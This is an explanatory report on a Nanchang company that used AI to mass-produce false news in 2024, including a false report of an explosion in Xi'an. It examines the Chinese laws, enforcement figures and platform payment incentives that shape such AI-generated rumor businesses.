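# The Nanchang company that mass-produced false news with AI, and the false report of an explosion in Xi'an (2024)

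## What the Nanchang company did and what the police disclosed

In April 2024 China's Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which directs the country's police, announced that officers in the southeastern province of Jiangxi had acted against a company in Nanchang, the provincial capital, that used artificial intelligence to fabricate news. At its peak the company's software produced 4,000 to 7,000 articles a day, most of them false, and police estimated its income at more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a day. One article falsely reported an explosion in Xi'an, a large city in northwestern China, in January 2024. Chinese journalists and media scholars were still citing the case a year later as an example of how cheap text generation affects online news.

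The company was a multi-channel network (MCN), a firm that runs or manages many social media accounts and earns money from their traffic, advertising or sales. MCNs are supposed to connect content creators with platforms and brands. But in *Hunting Accounts*, an investigation for China National Radio, Zhou Yifan and Sun Xin (2026) found that some firms use the MCN form as a shell for a few people to operate accounts in bulk. These firms depend on traffic revenue, which platforms pay to accounts based on their views, clicks or engagement.

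Many of the accounts that MCNs handle are what Chinese speakers call self-media (*zimeiti*), on which individuals or small firms publish news-like content outside the licensed news organizations. Wang Chenyao and Zhang Yulong (2025), in *Global Journalism Innovation Report 2024*, recall that their research team at Nanjing University once treated self-media as a "floating" concept, closer to journalism when an account works like a news outlet and closer to private talk when it works like a personal page. The Nanchang articles were closer to journalism, and Wang and Zhang describe most of them as false content in the style of news.

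"Rumor" (*yaoyan*) has a wider meaning in Chinese official usage than in everyday English. It covers false or unverified information spread in public, whether or not the person spreading it knew it was false. On 24 November 2026 China's Joint Internet Rumor-Refuting Platform, in *Ten Typical Cases of Using AI Tools to Fabricate and Spread Online Rumors* (2026), applied the word to a video of a "wolf" near a school in Inner Mongolia, after local forestry officials had identified the animal as a stray dog. The same bulletin carried the MPS's AI-rumor cases for the year, including a fake video of a glass bridge collapsing at the Zhangjiajie canyon and a social media post that a fan forged in a performer's name to vent a personal grievance. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* recounts examples from China's internet regulator, including a made-up death rate for people born in the 1980s and a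 supposed ban on food delivery in Guangzhou.

Police use a narrower term, "AI rumor", for cases like the one in Nanchang. A 2024 police notice, which the AI Incident Database preserves in translation as *Public security organs investigate and deal with online rumors*, defines it as the use of AI to generate false text, pictures, audio or video to create online rumors. The definition does not require the item to reach a certain number of people or cause a certain harm.

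### The report of an explosion in Xi'an

The Xi'an article is the least documented part of the case, and its link to the company has much weaker support than the description of the company's business. The fullest account of the company is by Wei Sijia, a reporter for the magazine *China Emergency Management*, whose article from the eighth issue of 2024 also appeared on the news site Huanqiu (环球网). Wei describes the firm's methods, output and income but does not mention Xi'an. Wang and Zhang do not mention the city either, nor does the Global Times, a state-run newspaper that returned to the case in March 2025. None of these accounts includes the article's headline or wording, the platform that carried it, the number of people who read it, who refuted it, or how officers traced it to an office in Nanchang.

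Two similar cases are easy to confuse with the false explosion report. The MPS list that included the Nanchang company also included a case from Chongqing, in which somebody used an AI tool to invent an "explosion accident". On 27 December 2023, a few weeks before the explosion report, two people surnamed Wang and Liu allegedly spread a false story about a burst underground heating pipe in Xi'an, using AI to combine collected information with misleading images. Their case comes from a list that Sichuan police released in July 2024, which the AI Incident Database summarizes in *Sichuan Province Beset by Numerous Fabricated AI-Generated Reports of Disasters and Crises*. The summary does not connect Wang and Liu with Nanchang.

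### The April list and the June broadcast

The ministry published its list on 12 April 2024, during a campaign against online rumors. Sixth Tone reported that a deputy head of the ministry's network security bureau had announced the campaign in December 2023. It was to run throughout 2024 and target paid posters and influencers who invent or exploit hot topics. An earlier round, which began in April 2023, had by then led to investigations of more than 6,300 people and the closure of 34,000 accounts.

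The ministry's list contained ten "typical cases", the Chinese term for cases that authorities select and publish to guide enforcement and deter others. They are not a sample of ordinary police work, and the MCN, which could produce thousands of articles a day, may have been chosen because it was extreme. The best-known case on the list was a single staged video by a blogger with millions of followers. *Ministry cracks down on online rumormongers* (Jiang Chenglong, 2025) recounts how the blogger, surnamed Xu, posted a video in February 2024 in which a restaurant worker in Paris handed back the lost homework of a Chinese schoolboy, "Qin Lang from Class Eight". Internet users tried to find the boy, who did not exist. Xu and the director of her company, Xue, had written a script and bought the homework booklets online.

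The false report appeared in January 2024, the police acted at some point before 12 April, and China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, covered the Nanchang company in June. The Global Times article *AI-powered, low-cost rumormongers make up 4,000 harmful messages a day*, which Beijing Normal University reposted, cites CCTV and dates the Nanchang police investigation to June. The investigation must have started earlier, because the ministry had listed the case two months before as one that the Jiangxi police had investigated and dealt with. Wang and Zhang, who also cite CCTV, say the media exposed the company in June but give no date for the police work. The newspaper most likely mistook the date of the broadcast for the date of the investigation. The police may have made further inquiries in June, but none of these sources mentions any.

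### How the company made its articles

According to Wei, someone entered keywords into the software, which automatically gathered material from the web and generated an article of between several hundred and a little over a thousand Chinese characters, roughly the length of an ordinary news story. The company added false pictures that seemed to belong to the event. Wei says the articles looked rich in information, although most of their content was invented.

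The last step was to publish the articles through accounts that could earn money from views. Wei does not describe this step in the Nanchang case, but according to the 2024 police notice, people in such cases usually generate articles with AI software, add real pictures to them and post them on platforms to collect rewards or attract traffic.

The software started from existing web pages, so the process resembles *xigao*, or article rewriting, in which someone alters other people's texts until they pass as original. Rewriting alone would produce plagiarism, but false details were also added somewhere between the keyword and the finished article, and neither Wei nor the Global Times identifies the point. Other cases from the same months suggest that this can happen when someone takes a real event, changes its location and adds casualties. On 27 May 2024, a magnitude 5.0 earthquake with its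 epicenter in Muli County, in the Liangshan region of Sichuan, damaged some houses and hurt nobody. A user with the surname Luo then posted a video, with AI-made pictures of destruction, that moved the epicenter to Xide County and added casualties. In another case, from the Sichuan list, a person with the surname Chen turned news of a bus crash in Chongqing into a fatal crash in Chengdu.

A language model can also make such changes unprompted, because it tends to fill gaps in its material with plausible detail. It is unclear whether the staff in Nanchang asked for disasters that had not happened or simply did not care whether the output was true. The answer affects how much blame they deserve.

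Such reports could be convincing. Wei examined a similar AI-written report, from January 2024, of a landslide in Yunnan that had killed eight people. Wei found it concise, complete and professional in its vocabulary, and at first glance much like an official media report.

### Output, income and what is missing

At its peak, the company produced 4,000 to 7,000 articles a day, or one every 12 to 22 seconds around the clock. Spending one minute on each of 7,000 articles would take about 117 hours, a full day's work for some fifteen people. The company can hardly have checked facts at that rate.

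The income looks modest for so many articles. If the firm earned 10,000 yuan on a day of peak production, the average article brought in about 1.4 to 2.5 yuan. This figure is rough because the estimate of daily income is "more than" 10,000 yuan and may describe ordinary days with fewer articles. A handful of widely read pieces may also have earned most of the money. Still, the figure suggests that the business could survive the failure of almost any single article, provided that each cost almost nothing to make.

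Both figures come from the police and reached the public through state media. Wei and the Global Times make clear that the income figure is a preliminary estimate, and neither compares it with platform payments or company accounts. The output figure has also changed in retelling. Wei and the Global Times give 4,000 to 7,000 as the peak, whereas Wang and Zhang write that the company generated that many every day. Multiplying a peak by the number of days would not give a sensible estimate of total production, and these writers do not say how many days the operation lasted.

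The claim that most of the articles were false is also imprecise. Wei and the Nanjing scholars both make it, but they give no count and don't explain how anyone sorted the true articles from the false ones. "Most" could mean just over half or nearly all. The three accounts also don't name the company, its software or the platforms that carried and paid for the articles. They give no readership figures, and without those the number of articles is a poor guide to the harm done. The income suggests that people read the articles, but the number of readers can't be estimated without the rate paid per view.

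### Who was punished

None of these accounts identifies anyone the police punished in Nanchang or specifies a penalty. Wei writes only that the rumor-makers in the cases the article mentions had all been punished. The Global Times reports no arrests. It refers to "suspects" in a case of spreading rumors and fabricating information to disrupt public order, wording taken from China's public-order rules.

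On 13 April 2024, the day after the list came out, the state news agency Xinhua published *China arrests over 1,500 for illegal acts related to cyberspace rumors*. That number is a national total for the campaign since December 2023, in which police had handled over 10,000 cases and punished more than 10,700 people. It does not show that anyone from the Nanchang company was arrested.

An administrative penalty is more likely. This is a warning, a fine or a short detention that police impose without a criminal trial, and it was the usual result in similar cases. Police gave one to the person who wrote the Yunnan landslide report, to Luo for the earthquake video, and to a man named Tian, who had used AI to invent the death of a woman after traffic police seized her electric bike. Xu and Xue were also given administrative penalties for the homework video and had to apologize publicly, and Xu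 lost her accounts. China Daily reported that in 2026 police in Datong penalized an employee named Zhao the same way for using AI to fabricate a workshop explosion that supposedly left a colleague with severe facial burns. But according to police, each of these people was punished for a single fabrication, while the Nanchang company fabricated news every day, so a heavier punishment there would not be surprising.

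## The authorities' case: inventing an emergency is a public-order offence

Chinese law covers false reports of explosions in the same clause as hoax calls to the police. Both can frighten people who are in no danger and tie up police officers, firefighters and doctors who may be needed elsewhere. Residents near the supposed site may flee or jam the emergency lines, and officials must find out whether anything has happened. On this view, the Nanchang company committed an offence by publishing invented disasters, even if it only wanted page views.

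Liu Deliang, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, told China Daily that rumors about natural disasters, food safety and the economy easily trigger panic and disorder. Officials add that AI makes the danger worse. The internet regulator of Shanxi province points to the "high realism, fast dissemination and strong misleading effects" of fake AI-generated content (Jiang, 2026, *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content*). The staff in Nanchang could invent a landslide by entering keywords, without needing to know how a news report sounds, as they once would have.

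A false report of an emergency is also easier to judge than most rumors. Local officials can usually find out within hours whether a bridge has collapsed, but they cannot check an opinion about the economy in the same way. Speed matters too, because a correction does little good once people have fled. The official case is therefore strongest for a report like the one about Xi'an, which made a factual claim about a danger in a particular place.

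The evidence of actual harm is weaker. On 24 November 2026 the ministry published ten typical cases of AI rumors from that year, which Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026) reproduces in full. Police wrote that four of the ten had caused public panic, but they gave no number of emergency calls, evacuations or wasted callouts. Unlike a hoax call, an online article diverts a patrol car only if readers or officials act on it, and nobody has shown that this happened in Xi'an.

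### The rumor provision

Police usually deal with rumors under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers misconduct too minor for the criminal courts. The legislature adopted it in 2005 and amended it in 2012. The Nanchang case came under that version, because a full revision adopted in June 2025 did not take effect until 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

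Article 25 of that text applied to anyone who spread rumors, falsely reported a danger, an epidemic or a police incident, or intentionally disturbed public order by other means. Police could detain the person for five to ten days and add a fine of up to 500 yuan (about $70). In minor cases the penalty was up to five days' detention or a fine of up to 500 yuan. The provision is now Article 29. A police table comparing the two versions, *《中华人民共和国治安管理处罚法》（2012版 VS 2025版）新旧对照表*, shows that the detention periods are unchanged but the maximum fine has doubled to 1,000 yuan. Legislators also added "disaster" to the list of false reports and put "intentionally" before "spreading rumors".

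The last change could matter when a person trusts a chatbot. In June 2026 police in Shehong, Sichuan, announced a penalty for a woman surnamed Dong, who had posted a story about a drunken man attacking bystanders with a knife. She had asked ByteDance's chatbot Doubao for a recent story that was true and verifiable, with an extremely sensational headline. The story it generated was made up. According to Jiang, police accepted that Dong believed AI-generated content to be truthful, but still punished her for fabricating and spreading false information. Jiang does not mention which article they applied. If it was Article 29, carelessness about the truth was enough for a penalty in practice, despite the new wording.

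When an organization like the Nanchang company breaks this law, police punish the managers and employees directly responsible (Article 18). They decide separately on each violation, but the combined detention cannot exceed twenty days (Article 16). They also confiscate the proceeds, which go to the treasury if there is no victim to repay (Article 11). These rules are the same in both versions of the law.

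The firm earned more than 10,000 yuan a day, so the maximum fine of 500 yuan for a violation was about a twentieth of one day's income. Confiscating its earnings could cost it far more, since a month at that rate would bring in 300,000 yuan. It is not known whether the Jiangxi police took any money.

The procedure is quick because no judge has to approve the penalty. Under the revised law, county-level police decide the penalty, and a local police station can issue warnings and fines of up to 1,000 yuan on its own. Police normally have thirty days to finish a case, with at most two extensions of thirty days each. The person punished can then ask for an administrative review or sue.

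### When a false report becomes a crime

Article 291-1, paragraph 2, of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to invent a danger, epidemic, disaster or police incident and spread it online or through other media, or to knowingly pass on such an invention. The act must also seriously disrupt social order. The penalty is up to three years in prison, or short-term custody or supervision in the community. If the consequences are serious, the penalty is three to seven years in prison.

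The criminal provision is therefore narrower in two main ways. It covers only the four kinds of emergency, whereas the administrative provision covers rumors in general. It also requires serious disruption, but sets no number of views, claimed deaths or emergency calls that would meet this test. Once police suspect a crime, the revised law requires them to send the case for criminal prosecution and forbids them to substitute an administrative penalty. The explosion falsely reported in Xi'an would probably count as a danger or a disaster, but too little is known about the false report's effects to judge whether the disruption was serious enough.

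Police in Gansu province treated a similar business as criminal in 2023. The cyber unit of a county police bureau noticed an article claiming that a train had killed nine people on 25 April. Zheng reports in *ChatGPT*, an article for the South China Morning Post, that officers found the claim on more than twenty accounts on Baijiahao, the blogging platform of the search company Baidu. They traced it to a company owned by a man surnamed Hong, whose accounts were registered in Shenzhen, far from Gansu. About ten days later they searched his home and computer and detained him.

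Police said Hong had written the story with ChatGPT. Hamilton (2023), in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*, reports 21 accounts and 15,000 views. Police took "criminal coercive measures" (also translated as "criminal compulsory measures") against Hong. These are restraints placed on a suspect before any conviction, such as detention, arrest or bail, so they do not show that a court found him guilty, or under which article.

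Hong's story closely resembles the false report of a landslide in Yunnan, but Hong faced a criminal case in Gansu, while the author of the landslide report received only an administrative penalty. The invented death tolls were almost the same (the landslide report claimed eight deaths), so they cannot explain the different treatment. One possible reason is organization, since Hong's company published the story on 21 accounts within a short period. If organization was the deciding factor, the Nanchang company was closer to Hong than to the author of the landslide report, and a criminal case in Nanchang would have been consistent with the one in Gansu.

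The ten cases of November 2026 do not make the boundary much clearer. Police took criminal compulsory measures in three of them and imposed administrative penalties in seven. Ma, who made the video of the Zhangjiajie glass bridge collapsing, and Wu, who made a video of floodwater nearly as high as the power lines at a Guangzhou night market, were criminal suspects. But Cao, who invented a norovirus outbreak with school closures in four provinces, received an administrative penalty, although an epidemic is one of the four subjects in Article 291-1. Police used nearly the same words about all three, saying that each had caused panic and disturbed public order. They did not call the disruption "serious" in any of the three summaries.

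The third criminal suspect, Han, had posted AI-made images and videos of himself in police uniform. Those posts are hard to describe as a false report of an emergency, and police may have suspected him of a different offence.

Only the bridge, the flood and the norovirus outbreak were clearly invented emergencies. The Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes several of the others, including a supposed seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan ($690 million) and a livestream seller's unauthorized use of a public figure's likeness. Liu's argument would also cover a fake video of a toxic-rice production line, because he includes food safety, but it does not easily extend to the livestream. The case for punishing false disasters thus supports punishing only some of what police treat as AI rumors.

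### Duties specific to AI

Three sets of rules add duties for people who make or use AI systems. The first, on "deep synthesis", took effect on 10 January 2023. Zheng reports that it defines the term as using technologies such as deep learning and augmented reality to generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It requires clear labels on synthetic photos and videos that could confuse the public. Hamilton notes that it also bans using these technologies to produce, publish or transmit fake news, and describes Hong's detention as one of the first enforcement actions under it.

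The second set, the interim measures on generative AI, followed on 15 August 2023. It forbids providers and users to generate content that other laws prohibit, including false and harmful information. Providers must use lawful training data and work to improve its accuracy. If they discover a customer using the service illegally, they must act, for instance by warning the customer or cutting off the service, and report the misuse to the authorities.

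Both the deep synthesis rules and the generative AI measures were in force when the Xi'an report appeared. The deep synthesis rules' ban on fake news fits the Nanchang company well. The generative AI measures are harder to apply, because they govern services offered to the public in China and exempt tools that a company uses only internally. If the staff used a public chatbot, its provider also had duties, but if they had their own software, the measures may not have covered it. The software has not been identified, and neither has any provider that should have noticed thousands of false articles a day.

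China's labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, too late to apply to this case. They require text, images, audio and video made with AI to carry visible or embedded identifiers, as Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) explains. Readers cannot tell from a label whether an explosion happened, and a company that fabricates news has good reason to leave the label off. But the rules make it easier for regulators to prove an offence, because a missing label is a violation even if nobody can establish that the story is false. TechNode reported in February 2026 that regulators had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, including fabricated stories and false incidents.

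### What the police and the regulator have counted

The MPS and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publish separate figures. The MPS counts cases and people, while the CAC mostly counts accounts and items of content. The figures may overlap, so they can't reliably be added together.

In April 2024, Xinhua reported a running total for the police campaign that produced the Nanchang case. Yang (2024) reported another that September in *National public security bodies crack down on online rumors*, and Jiang reported the total for 2024 in January 2025. The totals cover rumors of every kind, whether or not they were made with AI.

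| Period | Cases | People | Accounts closed | Items removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to mid-April 2024 | over 10,000 | over 10,700 | 63,000 | 735,000 | Xinhua |
| January to 19 September 2024 | over 27,000 | 31,000 | over 199,000 | over 1.56 million | Yang |
| All of 2024 | over 42,000 | over 47,000 | over 330,000 | over 2.52 million | Jiang |

The periods overlap, and the people in the third column did not all face the same consequence. Most of the 47,000 people Jiang describes as "apprehended" probably received administrative penalties rather than being arrested. In the campaign's first months, police arrested only about one person for every seven they punished.

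At a State Council press conference on 24 July 2026, the ministry said that in the first half of the year police had investigated more than 170 cases of people using AI tools to generate rumors and had dealt with more than 190 people. Yangtse Evening Post's *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (2026) carries the statement, which came from the state broadcaster CCTV. Police had also inspected AI services more than 600 times and taken over 30 enforcement actions, from warnings to closures. The ministry said it was pressing ahead with a law on preventing cybercrime and studying a system of security reviews for AI.

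At the 2024 rate, police would handle about 21,000 rumor cases of all kinds in half a year, so 170 is less than 1 percent of the total. Police may have failed to detect or record the use of AI in many other cases, but the figure gives little support to the idea that AI already accounts for most of their work on rumors.

The CAC's numbers are much larger because they cover more. Xuancheng Public Security Bureau's *公开曝光！累计处置10859个* (2024) reproduces a May 2024 notice in which the internet regulators reported that they had dealt with 10,859 accounts over rumors since January. A campaign against AI misuse followed in 2025. By June the regulator had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, and The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) lists AI-generated rumors among the targets of the campaign's next phase.

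The CAC announced another campaign in April 2026 and published results from its first phase on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation*. Xinhua reported that by 2 September regulators had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign also targeted violent or vulgar content, impersonation and material that infringed the rights of minors. The CAC did not say how many of the removed items were rumors or how many were false reports of emergencies.

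### Does punishment deter imitators?

After Dong's case, police in Shehong warned that AI was no "shield" or "invisibility cloak" for people who spread rumors. Such warnings can deter only would-be imitators who know about the penalties and expect to suffer them.

We can't tell from the counts whether they do. Police handled about 100 rumor cases a day up to 19 September 2024. The annual total implies about 145 a day for the rest of the year, if the ministry counted cases the same way both times. People may have spread more rumors that autumn. Police may also have assigned more officers to the campaign, searched more platforms or closed cases they had opened in the summer. Even if the campaign worked and people spread fewer rumors, the number of cases could have risen because police caught a larger share of them.

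The way police find these cases makes the problem worse. Officers discovered Dong's post on a routine online patrol, and the county cyber unit in Gansu spotted Hong's article itself. Fraud victims, by contrast, have a reason to report their losses whether or not an officer is looking. Yang (2026), in *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*, reports that telecom and online fraud had fallen year on year for eight consecutive months since October 2025. That is at least a claim about how much crime occurs, whereas the rumor figures measure what the authorities did. The decline does not prove deterrence either, since the police also credited public education and technical countermeasures.

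The number of cases is also a poor measure of false news. Police dealt with about 1.1 people per case both in 2024 and in the AI cases of early 2026, so the typical offender probably acted alone. The Nanchang company could produce several thousand articles a day, but it may count as a single case in these statistics. Closing it could have removed more false reports than hundreds of penalties for individual posts, while barely changing the number of cases. A better test would count false emergency reports on the same platforms before and after a campaign, using the same search method.

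Individual cases offer some evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Dong began posting sensational AI stories around the middle of 2025, about a year and a half after the police began their campaign. She continued for nearly a year, assuming that nobody would punish her, and earned a total of 15 yuan (about $2). Even a short detention or a fine would have far outweighed that, so a harsher penalty would probably have made little difference to her while she didn't know that a penalty existed.

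A company is more likely than someone like Dong to know the rules, and the more it publishes, the more likely police are to notice. But the administrative law limits detention to twenty days, however many false reports the company publishes. Unless police confiscate the proceeds, a company can profit from expanding even if it expects to be caught eventually. The threat of criminal prosecution is therefore more important for deterring companies than for deterring people like Dong.

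## The case against the platforms: paying for traffic makes fabrication profitable

Police in Yantai, Shandong province, broke up two groups that mass-produced hostile articles about electric carmakers. The suspects included a couple surnamed Gao, who said platforms had paid them about 1.8 million yuan in recent years, in more than fifty transfers. Police had detained both of them once before for posting negative content online, but this did not deter them, and they could still earn money from the platforms. Xinhua reporter Wang Yang describes the case in an article that the legal newspaper *Zhejiang Fazhi Bao* (2026) printed in April 2026.

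Critics of the platforms see these payments as the underlying cause of the problem. A platform that pays by views pays for a popular article whether or not it is true. Inventing an explosion takes seconds, while reporting on a real one can take a journalist a day, so the invented story needs far fewer readers to turn a profit. They argue that punishing everyone in the Nanchang office would only have made room for a competitor, which could earn the same money.

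Liu Junhai, a law professor at Renmin University of China, told Xinhua that platforms should stop basing rewards on traffic alone. Xue Zhang, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, argues in RSIS's *Battling Falsehoods on China's Short Video Platforms* (2025) that a platform sharing profits with creators is both "player" and "judge", which leaves room for superficial moderation. Even Communist Party propaganda officials in Zhejiang province make a similar argument. Their commentary account, Zhejiang Xuanchuan, wrote in *To Fix Online Disorder, Start with the Traffic Mechanism* (2025) that crackdowns had deterred some people but fell far short, partly because platforms sometimes made corrections that left their own commercial interests untouched. The commentary also calls for harsher penalties for people who fabricate.

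### From a bought account to a payout

An operator first needs accounts, usually many, because a single one earns very little. One group in Yantai used more than 30 MCN accounts to control over 8,000 personal ones. An MCN account generally cost more than 10,000 yuan, and a personal account registered in a real name cost a few dozen yuan. Some of the people whose names were used didn't know the accounts existed. One heard at a market that people were giving away stainless steel basins, and handed a phone to somebody who used it to register an account.

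Zhou and Sun found blank accounts for sale on a second-hand trading site for 5.98 to 49.98 yuan each. One seller offered 200 accounts a day with mainland Chinese phone numbers. The reporters asked to join the queue, and the next morning more than twenty orders were still ahead of them. Sellers cancelled each phone number after the sale and promised that the account would work for at least three months. In a follow-up, *Second-Hand Platform Bans Offending Accounts* (2026), the two reporters wrote that the trading site had replied on 13 November 2026 that it blocks such listings and bans the sellers.

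Platforms have different payment rules. In a case in Jinzhong, Shanxi province, the platform paid by views, and the operators withdrew the money through their MCNs' corporate bank accounts. Police in Guangzhou told Yan Min (2025), a reporter for the *Yangcheng Evening News*, that some platforms pay by clicks and replies. In a Shanghai case that Huanqiu covered in 2026, only newly registered users received the reward for "original" articles. The operators dropped each account when its rewards shrank and moved to a new one.

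Plain copying would not earn a reward for originality, and platforms look for accounts that post nearly identical text. Rewriting avoids both problems. In an example from Yantai, the owner of a Li Auto hybrid joked about having caught a "strange disease", the habit of charging the car every day to save on petrol. The software kept the opening line but turned the joke into a complaint that the new model would have massage seats and a fridge but the same old battery.

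Video has the same weakness. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, told China National Radio that AI can turn one script into dozens of versions with different pictures, voices and wording (*Manufacturing Antagonism, Playing Up Misery*, 2026). Checking whether two videos look alike is therefore no longer enough.

### What an article earns

The figure of 1.4 to 2.5 yuan per article at Nanchang may be too low, because it divides the company's estimated income by its peak output. On a day with 2,000 articles, the same income would come to 5 yuan per article. Wei does not break the income down, and some of it may have come from advertisers rather than platforms.

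Even 1.4 yuan an article can support a business. Police later reported that accounts in Jinzhong cost 20 to 50 yuan each. At those prices, an account publishing ten articles a day would pay for itself within about four days, unless the platform closed it or withheld payment before then. Fact-checking would make the articles unprofitable. At an assumed wage of 20 yuan an hour, ten minutes of checking would cost over 3 yuan, more than the article earned.

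The Shanghai operators seem to have earned even less. In March 2026 police caught two people, Liang and Guo, who, according to Huanqiu, had obtained about 4,000 accounts, published false articles about carmakers more than 700,000 times and made over 80,000 yuan. That is about 0.11 yuan per post, or 20 yuan per account. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* also reports the 700,000 posts and lists Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo among the targets.

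That is less than a tenth of the Nanchang figure, but the two are not directly comparable. The Shanghai police counted postings, so an article posted on ten accounts probably counts ten times. They also gave the 80,000 yuan as illegal profit, which may leave out the cost of the accounts. Liang and Guo posted between 1 and 6 a.m., when moderation was weaker, so they presumably had fewer readers.

An average this low makes more sense if most posts are expected to fail. An account seller told Zhou and Sun that people run many accounts because one or two posts might take off. Jiaru Tang and Patrik Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, describe the same approach among people who make AI videos for a living in *'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'* (2024). They interviewed Xiaonan, a laid-off internet worker with six TikTok accounts who earned more than $5,500 from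 the platform in one month. Xiaonan also sold lessons, many of them to housewives, students and unemployed people, and described earning from a "productivity gap" between people who use AI and people who don't. Tang and Wikström point out that the platforms profit too, because users see advertisements as long as they keep scrolling.

The ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026), a later study by Tang, Wikström and two colleagues, draws on fieldwork in China between 2023 and 2025. It reports that creators copied formats that had already gone viral, tested variations and quickly abandoned the failures. A typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month. A creator with that output and income would earn roughly 12 to 32 Australian dollars per video, many times what an article brought in at Nanchang. The creators reported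 these earnings themselves, though, and people who earn well may be more willing to talk.

The research also found many harmless videos, such as pets doing a "motorbike dance", which are a difficulty for the case against the platforms. Payment by views rewards anything cheap to make that people watch, so it explains mass production better than it explains lying. The link to lying is probably specific to news. A company can generate any number of dancing pets, but it cannot find 7,000 real and surprising events a day or afford to check them. The same pattern appears outside China. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that used AI-written scripts about the war in Ukraine. One of its channels claimed that Russia had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

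### What AI added

Another case disclosed in April 2024 involved much cruder software. Zhang Wenxi, in *AI Fake News Has Taken Over My Family Group Chat* (2025), writes that a program called "Emerald Ink" picked out popular topics on social media, replaced words with synonyms and rearranged phrases. It could produce 190,000 articles a day, 27 to 48 times the peak output at Nanchang, and its users posted them to more than 6,000 accounts to collect platform rewards. Articles could be mass-produced without a generative model, and platforms were already paying for them.

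Software that swaps synonyms needs an existing article and mostly repeats its claims, so a true original yields a clumsy but largely true copy. A generative model can write fluently about a landslide that never happened, without an existing article to work from.

AI rewriting can also make a true story false by leaving something out. Yan Hao, a police officer who worked on the Shanghai case, gave the example of a car that catches fire after a collision damages its battery. The AI version might omit the collision, so that the car seems to catch fire during normal driving. Liang and Guo could profit from such an error without planning it, and they published the output knowing they could not guarantee that it was true.

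The savings in labor are harder to measure, since the synonym software was automatic too. Yang Peng, deputy head of the Jinzhong cyber police, said AI rewriting could produce hundreds or thousands of articles a day at very low cost. The largest saving may be in editing, because a person no longer has to repair garbled sentences.

Less skilled people can also do the work. In 2023 police in Shaoxing, Zhejiang, arrested a group that used ChatGPT to make fake news videos. One member had left school after junior high and had never used a computer. Zhang reports that this woman learned to generate scripts and finished videos with a single click, the quickest in about a minute. But generative models only partly explain why so little skill is needed. One of the main suspects in Yantai had only a primary school education, and the groups there relied on ordinary account-management software, which found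 popular topics, supplied templates and tracked each account's earnings.

### The same business after Nanchang

In July 2024, three months after the MPS publicized the Nanchang case, three people surnamed Lü, Li and Meng started a similar business in Jinzhong. They registered more than 90 sole proprietorships in several cities and used them to set up over 50 MCNs, according to ifeng's *Jinzhong Cyber Police Crack a New Type of "Water Army" Case* (2026). A "water army" is a group of paid or fake commenters. Police linked the three to more than 7,800 accounts registered under real names.

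The business ran until Xiaomi, the phone and car manufacturer, complained to the police in April 2026 about a flood of negative articles. Yang Peng told Zhou and Sun that the group had no client, which would rule out a rival having paid for the articles. The group wrote about whatever was popular to earn money from the platform's revenue-sharing, so it could just as easily have attacked another company in the news.

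Police traced 1.6 million yuan in platform revenue to the 7,800 accounts, and the three suspects kept more than 500,000 yuan of it. The revenue averaged about 205 yuan per account, four to ten times the purchase price. Buying all the accounts at 50 yuan each would have cost 390,000 yuan, which leaves about 700,000 yuan unexplained. One suspect, a former programmer, said partners had supplied accounts, and those partners may have taken a share.

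The number of accounts is uncertain. In November 2026, Zhou and Sun reported 82 proprietorships, 55 MCNs and only about 2,000 purchased accounts. The August figure may include accounts that the group borrowed or that its partners ran. If so, each account the group bought may have earned more or less than 205 yuan.

Prosecutors charged the three with infringing citizens' personal information, an offence that covers trading in real-name accounts and does not require proof that any article was false. Police in Yantai suspected nine people of the same offence. In June 2026, police in Xi'an announced that they had caught three MCNs and 14 people who used AI to make false videos and posts about Xiaomi. ifeng reported that the case involved more than 340,000 yuan.

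These cases support the claim that punishing the Nanchang company left the incentive in place. They cannot show how many people the punishment deterred, because nobody counts the companies that people decided not to start. The cases were discovered largely because big manufacturers noticed the articles and went to the police. A false report of an explosion in a city doesn't damage any particular brand, so a business that only fabricates disasters could be harder to find.

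### What the regulator and the platforms did

On 23 April 2024, eleven days after the MPS list, the CAC began a two-month campaign against self-media accounts that would do anything for traffic. The Global Times' *China's cyberspace watchdog launches special campaign to crack down on self-media fabrication* (2024) reports that platforms had to verify the identities of the people behind profit-making accounts and enforce a limit of one account per person and two per enterprise. Accounts had to label AI-generated content and name their sources when they posted about current affairs.

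The first of the campaign's five targets was staged events, and the last was sensational "new yellow journalism". David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, reads the first as an unmistakable reference to the fake homework video from Paris. He sees the campaign as an example of movement-style governance, in which the authorities push an agenda through in bursts instead of applying rules steadily.

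The limit on accounts targeted the right part of the business. With two accounts each, fifty-five companies could have run only 110. But the Jinzhong group, which started just after the campaign was due to end, bought accounts in other people's names, and each of those people could have had just one registered account, within the limit. A strict identity check can catch such an account only if the platform also checks who is using it.

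Platforms say they now look for coordinated accounts. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle-sharing app, told Zhou and Sun that it searches for accounts that use the same script, act at the same time and lead to the same source of profit. Kuaishou, a short-video platform, told China National Radio that it examines devices and behavior, and can penalize an MCN along with its accounts. WeChat, Douyin and the news app Toutiao also stepped up deletions and bans against automated AI content in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Chinese Platforms Crack Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

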